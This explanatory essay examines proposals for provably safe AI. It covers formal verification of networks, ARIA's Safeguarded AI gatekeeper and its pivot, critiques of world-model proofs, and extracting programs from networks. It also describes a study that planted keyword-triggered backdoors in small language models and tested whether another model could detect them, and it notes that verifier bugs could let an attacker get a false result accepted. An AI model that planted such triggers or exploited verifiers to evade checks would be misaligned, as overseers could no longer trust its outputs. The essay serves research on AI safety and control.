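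Even the cautious model can be wrong. On ice, the brakes might slow the car at only 2 metres per second squared, and then the proof doesn't apply to the real car. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the system to monitor for signs that the model no longer matches the world. They also want a trustworthy backup controller, because switching off the controller of a moving car is also unsafe.

They give a simple formula for the remaining doubt. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and two steps per second, this lower bound is 99.3% for an hour of driving. For a thousand hours it falls below 0.1%. The car may still be perfectly safe, but guaranteeing that for so long would require an extremely reliable model.

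### Why not extract the driver instead?

Dalrymple and colleagues describe replacing networks with verifiable software as a complementary approach, and they mention both of Tegmark and Omohundro's routes to such software. They also explain why checking a network's actions may be easier than extracting its skill. For example, a verifier for chess needs only the rules, which fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is far more complex.

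The same difference applies to the car. The braking rule is one line of algebra, but good driving also includes recognizing a cyclist, guessing what she will do next and merging into traffic. The gate needs only the braking rule and trustworthy measurements of distance and speed, while extraction must also cover those other skills.

This advantage disappears when the world is more complicated than the skill. A program that adjusts a drug's dose might be short, while a model of the drug's effects on a patient is not. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the comparison is an empirical question whose answer may vary by field.

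### Proofs about the network itself

Komendantskaya's own version of the car has no gate. The network takes *v* and *p* as inputs and returns an acceleration. Someone must prove that, for every pair of inputs with *p* greater than *v*²/2*B*, the network brakes at least as hard as *B*. This is much harder to prove than the safety of a single action, because it covers every situation the network might face.

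The property researchers most often try to prove is robustness, which means that a small change to the input causes only a small change to the output. For a network *f* and a particular input *x̂*, it says that

‖*x̂* − *x*‖ ≤ ε implies ‖*f*(*x̂*) − *f*(*x*)‖ ≤ δ

for every *x*, where ε and δ are small numbers and the double bars measure distance. In image recognition, this could mean that no invisible change to a few pixels makes a pedestrian vanish. It is a useful property but a modest one. A network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust.

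Even this is hard to prove for a large network. Many networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and pass the input on unchanged when it is positive. Each unit has two cases, so 100 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Verification tools avoid checking most of these combinations by calculating a range of possible values for each unit. But the ranges tend to become too wide as the calculation moves through the network. For example, if *x* lies between 0 and 1, a tool that treats the two terms in *x* − *x* as independent will calculate a range of −1 to 1, though the result is always 0.

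Verification tools cannot usefully handle the language models that worry people most. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a very small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large. He adds that treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers makes the proof easier but irrelevant, because rounding errors cause real bugs. Omohundro agrees that direct proofs are unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

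With a faster tool, someone would also have to specify what to prove. The braking property is a relation between three numbers whose meanings are known. But nobody knows which relation between a language model's inputs and outputs means "gives no harmful advice", because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next.

Network verifiers can also be wrong. Komendantskaya reports that they have bugs and rounding errors, which an attacker could exploit to get a false result accepted. A mature verifier is too complicated to prove correct, so researchers check its answers instead, as Leroy's compiler does. For a verifier called Marabou, the check relies on Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying them by suitable non-negative numbers and adding the results gives a contradiction. For example, adding *x* ≥ 3 to −*x* ≥ −2 gives 0 ≥ 1. Marabou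 finds the multipliers, and the checker only has to multiply and add. Researchers have since written a version of the checker and proved it correct, the first such checker for neural networks. This makes the answers more trustworthy, but it doesn't help Marabou find answers for larger networks.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, set out to test the checker approach in practice. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that allows an AI's actions only if they meet a specification, and to show that it works in important industries. This was meant to persuade governments that powerful AI should run only behind such a gatekeeper.

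Power grids show why an industry might want this. Britain's future grid will include millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries, too many for traditional central control. AI could coordinate them, but grid operators haven't adopted the most promising method because it lacks safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA funded nine teams to apply the approach to particular industries, including an Oxford team working on power grids.

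Seven months later, ARIA cancelled an £18 million funding competition shortly before applications closed. The money was meant for a non-profit organization that would develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help.

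Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, gave a second reason in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan. Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient instead of trying to build that agreement. The £18 million went into open-source tools that help large numbers of AI agents write mathematical models, specifications and proofs. The programme's first area of application is cybersecurity, and it ends in late 2027.

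By autumn 2026 ARIA was looking for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the teams work in eight-week cycles and use AI to produce proofs that would otherwise be infeasible, and a separate partner attacks each system they verify. The first deadline in this round was 31 October, with decisions due a month later.

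Neither reason for the change was a technical failure of the gatekeeper. But the idea has lost the large demonstration meant to prove its worth, and its best-known advocate, Dalrymple, has become less hopeful. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he told the Guardian that economic pressure leaves too little time for the science that would make advanced AI reliable. The next best thing, he said, is to control and mitigate the harm.

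The new programme is closer to Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal in one way, because its first products are ordinary software with proofs that AI helped to write. But it doesn't try to replace neural networks, and Ammann still wants it to cover systems that contain them. She concedes that directly proving that a network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible. Her alternative is to find a certificate, a compact mathematical object whose existence guarantees the property. Certificates are hard to find but easy to check. The margin in the car example is one. Nobody could write one down by hand for a power grid, so the plan is to train a second network to find it.

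### One safeguard among several

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but complains that many papers promise too much. He has spent years working on related tools. His library, Hypothesis, generates random inputs to test whether a program has the properties its author wants, and about a million developers use it. Dalrymple and colleagues thank him for feedback on their paper.

Hatfield-Dodds separates four things that are easy to confuse: the properties people want to be always true or never true, the specification that describes what the system does, the implementation that does it, and the reality in which the result matters. Each gap between them causes serious difficulty for formal methods.

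For the car, the property is that it never hits anyone. The specification is the braking rule, which leaves out pedestrians. The implementation is code running on a particular chip, and reality includes ice. A proof that the code follows the braking rule fully closes the gap between specification and implementation, but it doesn't narrow the gap between the property and the specification or the gap between the implementation and reality.

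He objects that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem without solving it, because someone must still show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather researchers spent that time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

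Both points are right, and threat modelling also puts assumptions in writing. The proof adds a guarantee that nobody has overlooked a case within the model. If the danger comes from ordinary accidents, a good list of threats and plenty of testing may cover almost everything that will happen. Full coverage is worth much more against an intelligent opponent who searches for a case everyone missed, provided the opponent can't simply attack the assumptions instead.

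Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to use AI to write verified software. But he denies that it can replace safety work on generally capable AI, because he expects machine learning to remain better at many tasks and thinks people can easily turn a tool into an agent. Some networks will therefore remain in use, and someone has to deal with their risks.

Andrew Dickson made a longer case in 2024, beginning with existing engineering practice. Engineers used a formal verification tool to check the software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. The tool could show that the software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the landing would succeed or even that a transistor wouldn't fail. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.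 He also argues that proofs that a drone will never hurt anyone would be so valuable that somebody would already be selling them if they were remotely practical.

From this he concludes that, in the near future, proofs will cover only rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. They will not cover threats that are hard to model, which include most of the worst ones. He gives the example of a chatbot that must not spread misinformation. Its developer can't know whether a reply will end up in a private email or a political speech, and even a genuine photograph misleads people when taken out of context.

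Dickson also doubts that better AI will make the approach work in time. He accepts that AI will help find proofs, but argues that modelling the world and gathering data about it is harder. Human experts have spent millions of hours on that work, and an AI as good as a human expert would only add more hours of the same kind. Ammann's plan partly supports him. She expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and people will still have to examine these carefully. But Dickson's argument assumes that AI will stay near the human level for a while and that extra hours will make little difference. Faster computers and thousands of AI experts working without rest could speed up modelling a good deal, though they can't speed up an experiment that takes years.

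His last limit is that checking a proof doesn't show that it applies to the system in use. A person using a chatbot over the internet, for example, can check the proof but can't tell whether it describes the program at the other end. For a physical machine, someone would have to keep inspecting the wiring. Dalrymple and colleagues hope for hardware that reveals tampering and responds by erasing its secret keys. Ammann lists this among the problems her programme still has to solve.

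Omohundro thinks the critics have the argument backwards. He repeats the 2023 paper's warning that powerful AI will exploit systems that lack proofs, though he doesn't claim that proofs make safety easy. His opponents can accept the warning and still deny that the proofs are available, since needing a proof doesn't make it possible to get one.

In practice, the two sides are closer than the title of Hatfield-Dodds's talk suggests. He wants a portfolio of methods, and Dalrymple and colleagues also call for one, ranging from tests that take little effort to proofs. They disagree about whether the most dangerous systems will need a guarantee and how much of the physical world a guarantee can cover.

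### The DNA machine

The disagreement over the physical world has come to centre on one example, the DNA synthesis machine, which builds DNA to order from a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. Biologists use these machines every day, but somebody could also use one to make a dangerous virus, perhaps one that an AI had designed. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that the machines should not make anything until they receive a proof of safety.

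Hatfield-Dodds takes this to mean a proof that the DNA is safe for humans, and he calls it a request for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. A proof would also require quantum chemistry far beyond anything now possible.

Dickson argues that mathematical proof works on complete sets of rules, which biology lacks. A genetic sequence can do harm in many ways, for instance as the genome of a new virus or as an insertion into a human cell. He thinks that predicting precisely what a new virus will do would require simulating it together with a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them more complicated.

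Even with perfect rules, a simulation also requires the starting state of everything in it. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes, and it would show only one brain at one moment.

Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never meant anything like this. They assume a whitelist of sequences that a biosafety board has already judged safe. The proof only has to show that the machine will make nothing else, however clever the AI that gives it orders. Today's tools can handle this because comparing an order with a list only involves strings of letters. Other defenders of the approach have also accused the critics of attacking a proposal nobody made, noting that Dalrymple and colleagues speak of synthesizers that provably cannot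 make "certain pathogens".

But the critics had some reason for their reading. The same paper contains a more ambitious example, a "bioengineering agent" that judges any sequence and verifies that the sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative limit. The agent needs a world model of the relationship between molecular structure and disease, and Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson say nobody has such a model.

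The whitelist resolves the objection about simulating bodies, but only by weakening the guarantee. The proof now shows that the board approved the DNA, not that the DNA is harmless. The board relies on experiments and judgement, as regulators do now, and the machine will reproduce any mistake the board makes.

A whitelist also blocks much useful work. There are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible sequences of only 20 letters, and a typical gene has many hundreds of letters. A researcher who designs a new protein wants a sequence that nobody has made before, so it won't be on the list. The board could approve short fragments in advance, but then somebody could order harmless-looking fragments and join them. A list of forbidden sequences would restrict researchers less, but it doesn't settle how much a known virus has to change before it is safe. It also offers no protection against a new virus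 that resembles nothing on the list.

### How far conservative models reach

Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, a co-author of the 2024 paper, give a more general reply. They argue that people can design systems to be verifiable, and use models that err on the side of caution, rather than having to verify the world as they find it. An engineer who can't predict the exact load on a bridge can still design for more than the largest load she expects.

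This works well for the car because a larger gap is always safer, so the designer can be vague about the driver in front and compensate by requiring more distance. Biology has no obvious equivalent, because nobody knows a simple quantity that measures how far a sequence is from being dangerous. The only cautious model available is therefore the whitelist, which forbids everything unfamiliar.

Omohundro also disputes that the rules are missing. He cites physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that known physics fully describes the basic workings of everyday life, up to energies of 10¹¹ electronvolts. A chemical bond involves fewer than 10 electronvolts. Critics answer that nobody can calculate most everyday events from those laws. One says that someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure. Carroll's claim is compatible with this, since he says only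 that the basic laws are known, not that anyone can derive biology from them.

Omohundro is right that a law can be used without simulation. Consider a weight on a spring of stiffness *k*, with no friction. Its total energy *E* never changes, and the energy stored in the spring, *kx*²/2, can't be more than *E*. A two-line proof therefore shows that the distance *x* from the resting point can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*). The margin in the car example works the same way. But somebody has to find such a quantity, and critics doubt that brains, or anything similarly complex, have a useful one.

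Another objection is that bridges built to the design rules usually stand, but the people who follow those rules want them to stand. A designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably follow every rule and still make it collapse. Omohundro agrees that today's engineering practice would not withstand a powerful adversary, and says this is why he wants proofs that cover everything a specified class of adversaries could do. Such a proof depends on how well that class is described. If the description includes only attackers who send data over a network, the proof offers no protection against one who bribes a technician.

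These replies apply best where people control most of the system, as with chips, locks and communication links, and can describe danger with a few measurable quantities. They apply least well to living things and human behaviour.

Extracting an algorithm into verified software avoids the dispute only when the software's task is digital. A specification for sorting a list, compressing a file or translating a program can describe the task completely, and the only physical thing the proof depends on is the computer. If a neural network discovered a better way to drive and AI turned it into readable code, the controller would be much easier to reason about, but a proof that the car won't crash would still need a model of the brakes, the road and other drivers, which would be no easier to build.

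Some tasks that look digital have the same problem. One critic, who strongly supports proof-carrying code, accepts that a program could carry a proof that it does what its author wants and resists attack. But he asks how anyone could prove that a series of ordinary requests from the program will never trigger an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet. Such a proof would need a description of every server the program might contact, including its undiscovered bugs.

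## Getting knowledge out of a neural network

Even for a purely digital task, the proposal fails if nobody can write down what the network has learned. Tegmark and Omohundro's two routes to a program have both produced results. In one, researchers working from outside have turned very small trained networks into short programs. In the other, large language models have themselves written new algorithms and enormous mathematical proofs, but the ability to find them stayed in the models.

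### Turning hidden numbers into a program

Tegmark's toy example, the network that learned to add binary numbers, comes from a method called MIPS. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, explain how it works. It handles recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and have only a short row of numbers, the hidden state, as memory. At step *i* the network combines the previous hidden state *h* with the new input *x* and then calculates an output *y*:

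*hᵢ* = *f*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *xᵢ*) and *yᵢ* = *g*(*hᵢ*)

Here *f* and *g* are small networks with trained parameters. MIPS replaces both with formulas in four steps:

1. It trains networks of many sizes and looks for the smallest one that gets every example in a test right.
2. It tidies that network's parameters. Many sets of parameters produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, doubling a hidden number changes nothing if everything that uses the number first halves it. MIPS exploits this freedom to make the parameters simple, and rounds any that end up within 0.01 of a whole number.
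3. It records the hidden states for many inputs and looks for the pattern that bits or whole numbers would leave. Suppose a hidden number takes only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. Every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the network is storing 1, 2, 4 and 5 in the form 1.5*k* + 0.2.
4. It lists in tables what *f* and *g* do to these bits or whole numbers, then searches for the simplest formula that fits each table.

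The formulas go into a ready-made Python loop. The method uses no language model and no human code, so in principle it could find an algorithm that nobody has thought of.

For binary addition, the network receives one bit of each number at every step, starting with the lowest. Its hidden state is two numbers, so each state is a point on a plane. When Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 of these points, they fell into four tight clusters, as expected if the state stores two bits. There are 24 ways to match the four clusters with the four possible pairs of bits. MIPS tries them all and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. One of the two bits is the output and the other is the carry, as in addition by hand.

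The next state depends only on how many ones there are among the old carry and the two new input bits:

| Number of ones | Output bit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

To add 3 + 1, or 11 + 01 in binary, the program starts with the lowest bits, 1 and 1, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. The next bits are 1 and 0, which with the carry again make two ones, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. In the third step only the carry is left, so it outputs 1. Read from the highest bit down, the result is 100, which is 4. The program never uses the previous output bit, so the only useful information in the network's memory is the carry bit.

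The researchers then translated the program into Dafny by hand, added the necessary conditions and proved it correct. They write that the program adds any binary numbers, but the proof they print covers only 10-bit numbers. The example goes all the way from training data to verified code, but it didn't need a proof, because a computer could have tried all 2²⁰ (about a million) pairs of 10-bit numbers in seconds.

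An extracted program can also be correct without being readable. One network learned to add up the last five numbers in a list. MIPS produced two quite different programs from it, depending on whether it tidied the parameters first. One stores the last five numbers and adds them. The other has starting values such as 198 and 483 and updates one variable to *b* − *c* − *d* − *e* + *x* + 480. This would matter less for the proposal than for most interpretability research, because a proof checker can handle formulas that people find hard to read.

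### How far MIPS got

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, after discarding any that their networks couldn't learn, and it solved 32. GPT-4 Turbo, the OpenAI model they used for comparison in January 2024, solved 30 but missed 13 that MIPS solved. The conditions were unequal, because GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts and one example list with its answer, while each network trained on millions of examples. Language models have since improved so much that the score is mostly of historical interest.

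MIPS only decoded networks with seven or fewer numbers in their hidden state. It failed on the largest network in the benchmark, which had 81.

The method also failed on some very small networks. In some, the hidden states were noisy, so a few entries in the tables were wrong and no simple formula fitted. Others did not store whole numbers. For example, a network that must output which of two numbers is more common in a list can keep its tally as a continuous quantity, which leaves no clusters to find. Michaud and colleagues thought both problems could probably be fixed, and called their work a modest first attempt.

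### Programs from transformers

Language models are transformers, not recurrent networks. A transformer reads many positions of a text at once and uses parts called attention heads to move information between them. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts RASP programs from small transformers. RASP is a family of programming languages designed to describe what transformers compute.

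The first step is to rewrite the network as a program that does exactly the same thing, given one simplifying assumption about how the network rescales its numbers. This is always possible, but the program has too many variables to be useful as it stands. It starts with two, one for the words and one for their positions. In every layer, each attention head makes a new version of every existing variable, and the rest of the layer adds one more. With 12 layers of 12 heads, the shape of the smallest GPT-2 model, the program would have about 5 × 10¹³ variables.

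The hard part is making the program small. Huang and colleagues remove pieces when doing so hardly changes the output, pruning as they go so they never have to write out the full program. They then try to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations from a library, such as "find the positions with the same word as this one".

This often produced short, readable programs. Some copied text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeating what came next. Others counted brackets or found the most common symbol by tallying how often each one appeared.

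The method worked on networks that could handle longer inputs than those they had trained on. It failed on networks that could not, and Huang and colleagues suggest that these rely on more tangled mechanisms. This pattern is encouraging for Tegmark and Omohundro, since they would most want to extract knowledge from networks that have learned a general rule. But all the tasks were formal ones with known short programs, so the experiments don't show what happens when no short program exists.

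Huang and colleagues accept a program if it matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. This isn't a safety problem for the proposal, because people would check the program against their specification, not the network. But the program could lose some of the network's ability if the network was right on the inputs where they differ.

### Exact copies, but of networks that a model wrote

Two language models have extracted what at first appears to be the complete program of a much larger network. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) studied a network of 20,486 parameters that plays the video game Breakout. They gave its parameters, its layout and the rules of the game to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and asked for an equivalent Python program. The models could analyse the parameters but not run the network.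 Within about six minutes, each had written a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

But another model, Astra, had written this network's parameters directly from a plan, without any training, so the models were recovering a program that Astra had put in. Only 815 of the parameters were nonzero, and most of those were large enough to act as on/off switches. Two units tracked the ball's direction, four predicted where it would land, and the next layer moved the paddle there.

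Ordinary training produced a very different kind of Breakout network, in which nearly all the parameters were in use and most were small. Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on three more games and asked Astra to work out what each network did from its parameters alone. Astra consistently recovered the layout of the board, such as the nine holes in Whac-A-Mole, but mostly missed how the games worked. In Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by choosing the action that otherwise does nothing, but Astra described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them.

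Most of the layout was visible in the first layer, where each parameter belongs to a known square of the board. A person can also see it in a simple heatmap. The comparison with Breakout isn't quite fair, because Astra had no tools for the trained networks. Still, the only exact copies in the study were of networks that a model had written.

Goworek and colleagues also trained small language models with 190 million parameters and poisoned some of them so that they would produce gibberish after a secret keyword. Astra had to pick the poisoned model out of a pair by reading the parameters. It was right 10 times out of 10 when the poisoned data was mixed in throughout training, and 7 times out of 10 when it came only at the end. Random guessing would get at least 7 out of 10 about one time in six. Astra never found the keyword or described what the poisoning did.

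This was a three-day project, and the models under test wrote most of the code for it, so the exact scores deserve some caution, though the general picture is plausible. Interpretability methods exist for large language models, but Goworek and colleagues point out that these can produce millions of features, far more than anyone can read. They suggest that AI agents could take over the repetitive inspection. Much work would still remain to turn a list of features into a program that does the model's job.

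### What understanding buys in a proof

The proposal assumes that understanding a network makes it easier to prove things. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on 151 small transformers that take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest.

The first step was to work out the algorithm the network uses. The network gives each of the four numbers a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number goes up by 1. It then mostly copies the number with the most weight. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 41, for example, 41 gets about 77% of the weight.

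There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. It is therefore possible to prove how accurate a network is by running it on all of them, and Gross and colleagues compared this with shorter proofs:

| Proof | Computer operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
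| Use the whole account of the algorithm | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof works because the network takes a weighted average. If no single smaller number can pull it to the wrong answer, a mixture of smaller numbers can't either. Using this fact makes the proof about 4 million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. The third proof is 16 times shorter again, but it guarantees much less, even though the networks are no worse. The account of the algorithm is only approximately true of them, and the proof has to assume the worst about everything the account leaves out.

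Those worst cases add up quickly. If a hundred independent errors are each +1 or −1, the size of their total will typically be around 10, but a proof that uses no information about how they combine has to allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of a network's tables separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why the errors don't pile up. This could be a much bigger obstacle in networks with many layers than in their one-layer networks.

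The better the simple account fitted a network, the more accuracy a proof of the same length could guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of how a network works. Researchers turn the explanation into a verifier, then measure how strong a guarantee it gives and how much computation it needs.

For Tegmark and Omohundro, I think the more important lesson is a different one, and it favours them.

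The network's remaining errors matter only while people keep using it. An ordinary program that compares four numbers is a few lines long, is easy to prove correct and is right on all 16.8 million inputs, while the average network gets about 13,000 of them wrong. Replacing the network with the program removes the part that was hard to bound. This works here because that part was only noise, but in a large network, the part without visible structure may account for much of its ability.

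### Programs that a language model proposes

The other route is to ask the model to write the algorithm, without examining its parameters. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) is an early example. People write a program with one important function missing, and a second program that scores the result. A language model is given some of the best versions of the function so far and writes a new one. The scoring program runs the new version and, if it scores well, adds it to the collection from which the model gets its next examples. Most attempts are useless, but this doesn't matter because the scoring is automatic.

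One of FunSearch's discoveries is a rule for packing items into bins when the items arrive one at a time and the later ones are unknown. A standard rule called best fit puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. FunSearch found a short program that does this only when the item would almost fill the bin. Otherwise it usually chooses a bin with more space.

Suppose one bin has 60 units free and another has 80, no item is smaller than 20, and items of 45, 60 and 35 arrive in that order. Best fit puts the 45 into the first bin, which leaves 15 units, too few for any item. The 60 then goes into the second bin, which leaves 20, so the 35 needs a new bin. The discovered rule puts the 45 into the second bin, which leaves 35. The 60 then fills the first bin and the 35 fills the second.

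This is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro want. The rule is short, people can read it, and it runs without a neural network. It would be easy to prove that it never overfills a bin. But whether it saves bins depends on which items arrive, and FunSearch established the savings only by testing.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, edits whole programs instead of one function. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications, so applying it recursively to 4 × 4 matrices takes 49. The specification for this problem is complete because the result must equal the ordinary matrix product, and anyone can check that it does by expanding the algebra.

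In both systems, the language model makes suggestions and the scoring program selects among them, so the final program may contain an idea that was not in the model when the search began. Neither system extracts an algorithm from the model's parameters. The method also needs a scoring program, which is easy to write for bin packing and multiplication but not for giving good advice.

### Mathematics exported as Lean proofs

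In mathematics, a proof checker can score the results. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

The largest piece of knowledge extracted from a neural network so far is a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed.

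The evidence that it is correct goes well beyond the press report of "full confidence". The Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement the next day, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints. It lists four checks:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already part of Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
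- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers accepted the exported proof, including Lean's official kernel.

Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. All the checkers worked on an export that contained no executable code, so nothing hidden in the 17 million lines could interfere with them.

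Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a separate log. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that he confirmed that all 175,187 modules compile and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because an author could otherwise add the conclusion as an extra assumption. The verified results also include a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions, but not still broader versions.

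Official recognition will take longer because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In December the institute had not decided how to treat a proof that relied so heavily on AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge published it before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

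This strongly supports Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that people need to understand only the specification and the proof checker. But few specifications will be as good as this one. Mathematicians have studied the Riemann Hypothesis for more than 160 years and know exactly what it means.

### The proof is not the skill

Claude's proof would remain valid if Anthropic deleted Claude. But proving the next major conjecture would still take Claude or something like it, because the 17 million lines do not include the ability to find new proofs.

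*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes a letter that gives an example of that ability. In it, Alpöge describes how he and Claude worked. He had steered the project toward combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting. The full argument needed a long chain of a certain construction, and for a sum of length *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*. Alpöge says this line alone would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. Lean can confirm that the finished argument is valid without an explanation of why Claude thought of √*X*, and nobody has written that explanation down as a program.

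The packing rule has a similar limit. It is an exportable skill, because it can pack items that nobody has seen before, but it can't produce new packing rules.

How much this matters depends on the job. Someone has to find a compression method, a scheduling rule or a proof only once, and then everyone can use it without the network. Tegmark's vision of tool AI fits such work well. Software that does the work of a translator or a doctor faces a new case every time, so it needs the skill itself. If that skill can't be moved out of the network, people must either do without it or keep running the network. They could run it only inside a laboratory and release only verified results, but they would still be using an unproven network and would have to check its output for every new case.

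Goworek and colleagues ran a small experiment on a skill of this kind. They asked Astra to write the parameters of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, in one reply, with no images and no tools. Its networks averaged 49.6% accuracy. A network of the same shape trained on 60,000 images reached 96.7%, and comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82%. Astra could describe strokes and loops, but its description captured much less than the data did. It would surely have done better with tools and a chance to test its work, so the experiment shows that the skill is hard to write down from a description, but not that no program for it exists.

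Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof doesn't generalize far beyond abstract areas such as mathematics and coding. Results in those areas are also unusually easy to export, because a computer can check whether they are right.

### Measuring the extractable share

Tegmark's conjecture that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of what they know is testable. For one task, let *N* be the network's score when it does the task itself, *P* the score of the program it writes, with the network switched off, and *B* the score from guessing. The extractable share is then

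(*P* − *B*) / (*N* − *B*)

The digit experiment shows how the formula works, assuming that guessing gets 10% of the digits right. With the trained network as the standard, Astra's networks reach (49.6 − 10) / (96.7 − 10), or about 46%, and the average images reach about 83%. These figures don't test the conjecture, because the trained network didn't write either alternative. A proper test would compare each model's program with that model's own performance.

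It would also need a series of models from weak to strong and a list of tasks fixed in advance. Some tasks should have no known good program, since a model could otherwise repeat code from its training data. The program's size would have to be limited, or a model could write out another neural network and call it a program. For provably safe AI, only programs with a proof that they meet a useful specification should count.

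Goworek and colleagues provide part of such a test. They asked successive models to write a Python program that plays a video game. On the game Asterix, programs by two models from late 2025 scored about 30, while one by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, scored 301. Each score comes from a single program, but the jump is large. They did not measure how well the same models play when they choose every move themselves, so we cannot divide by *N*. These results suggest that the amount models can export is growing quickly, but they do not show whether it is growing faster than what the models can do.

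## How well AI writes code together with its proof

Tegmark and Omohundro want both a program and its proof, so a Python program that plays a video game well is not enough on its own. AI's scores at writing single functions with their proofs have risen so fast that some benchmarks from 2025 are already too easy. But the best AI agents still get stuck on projects where many functions have to work together.

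### The vericoding benchmark

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues released 12,504 formal specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. They took some from earlier benchmarks, including DafnyBench (782 Dafny programs), VERINA (189 Lean tasks) and CLEVER (161 Lean tasks), and deleted the code and proofs. A language model wrote others from Python programming exercises or from the documentation for NumPy, a numerical library. The researchers also wrote BigNum, a set of 62 tasks on the large-number arithmetic used in cryptography. Language models then translated many of the specifications between the three languages.

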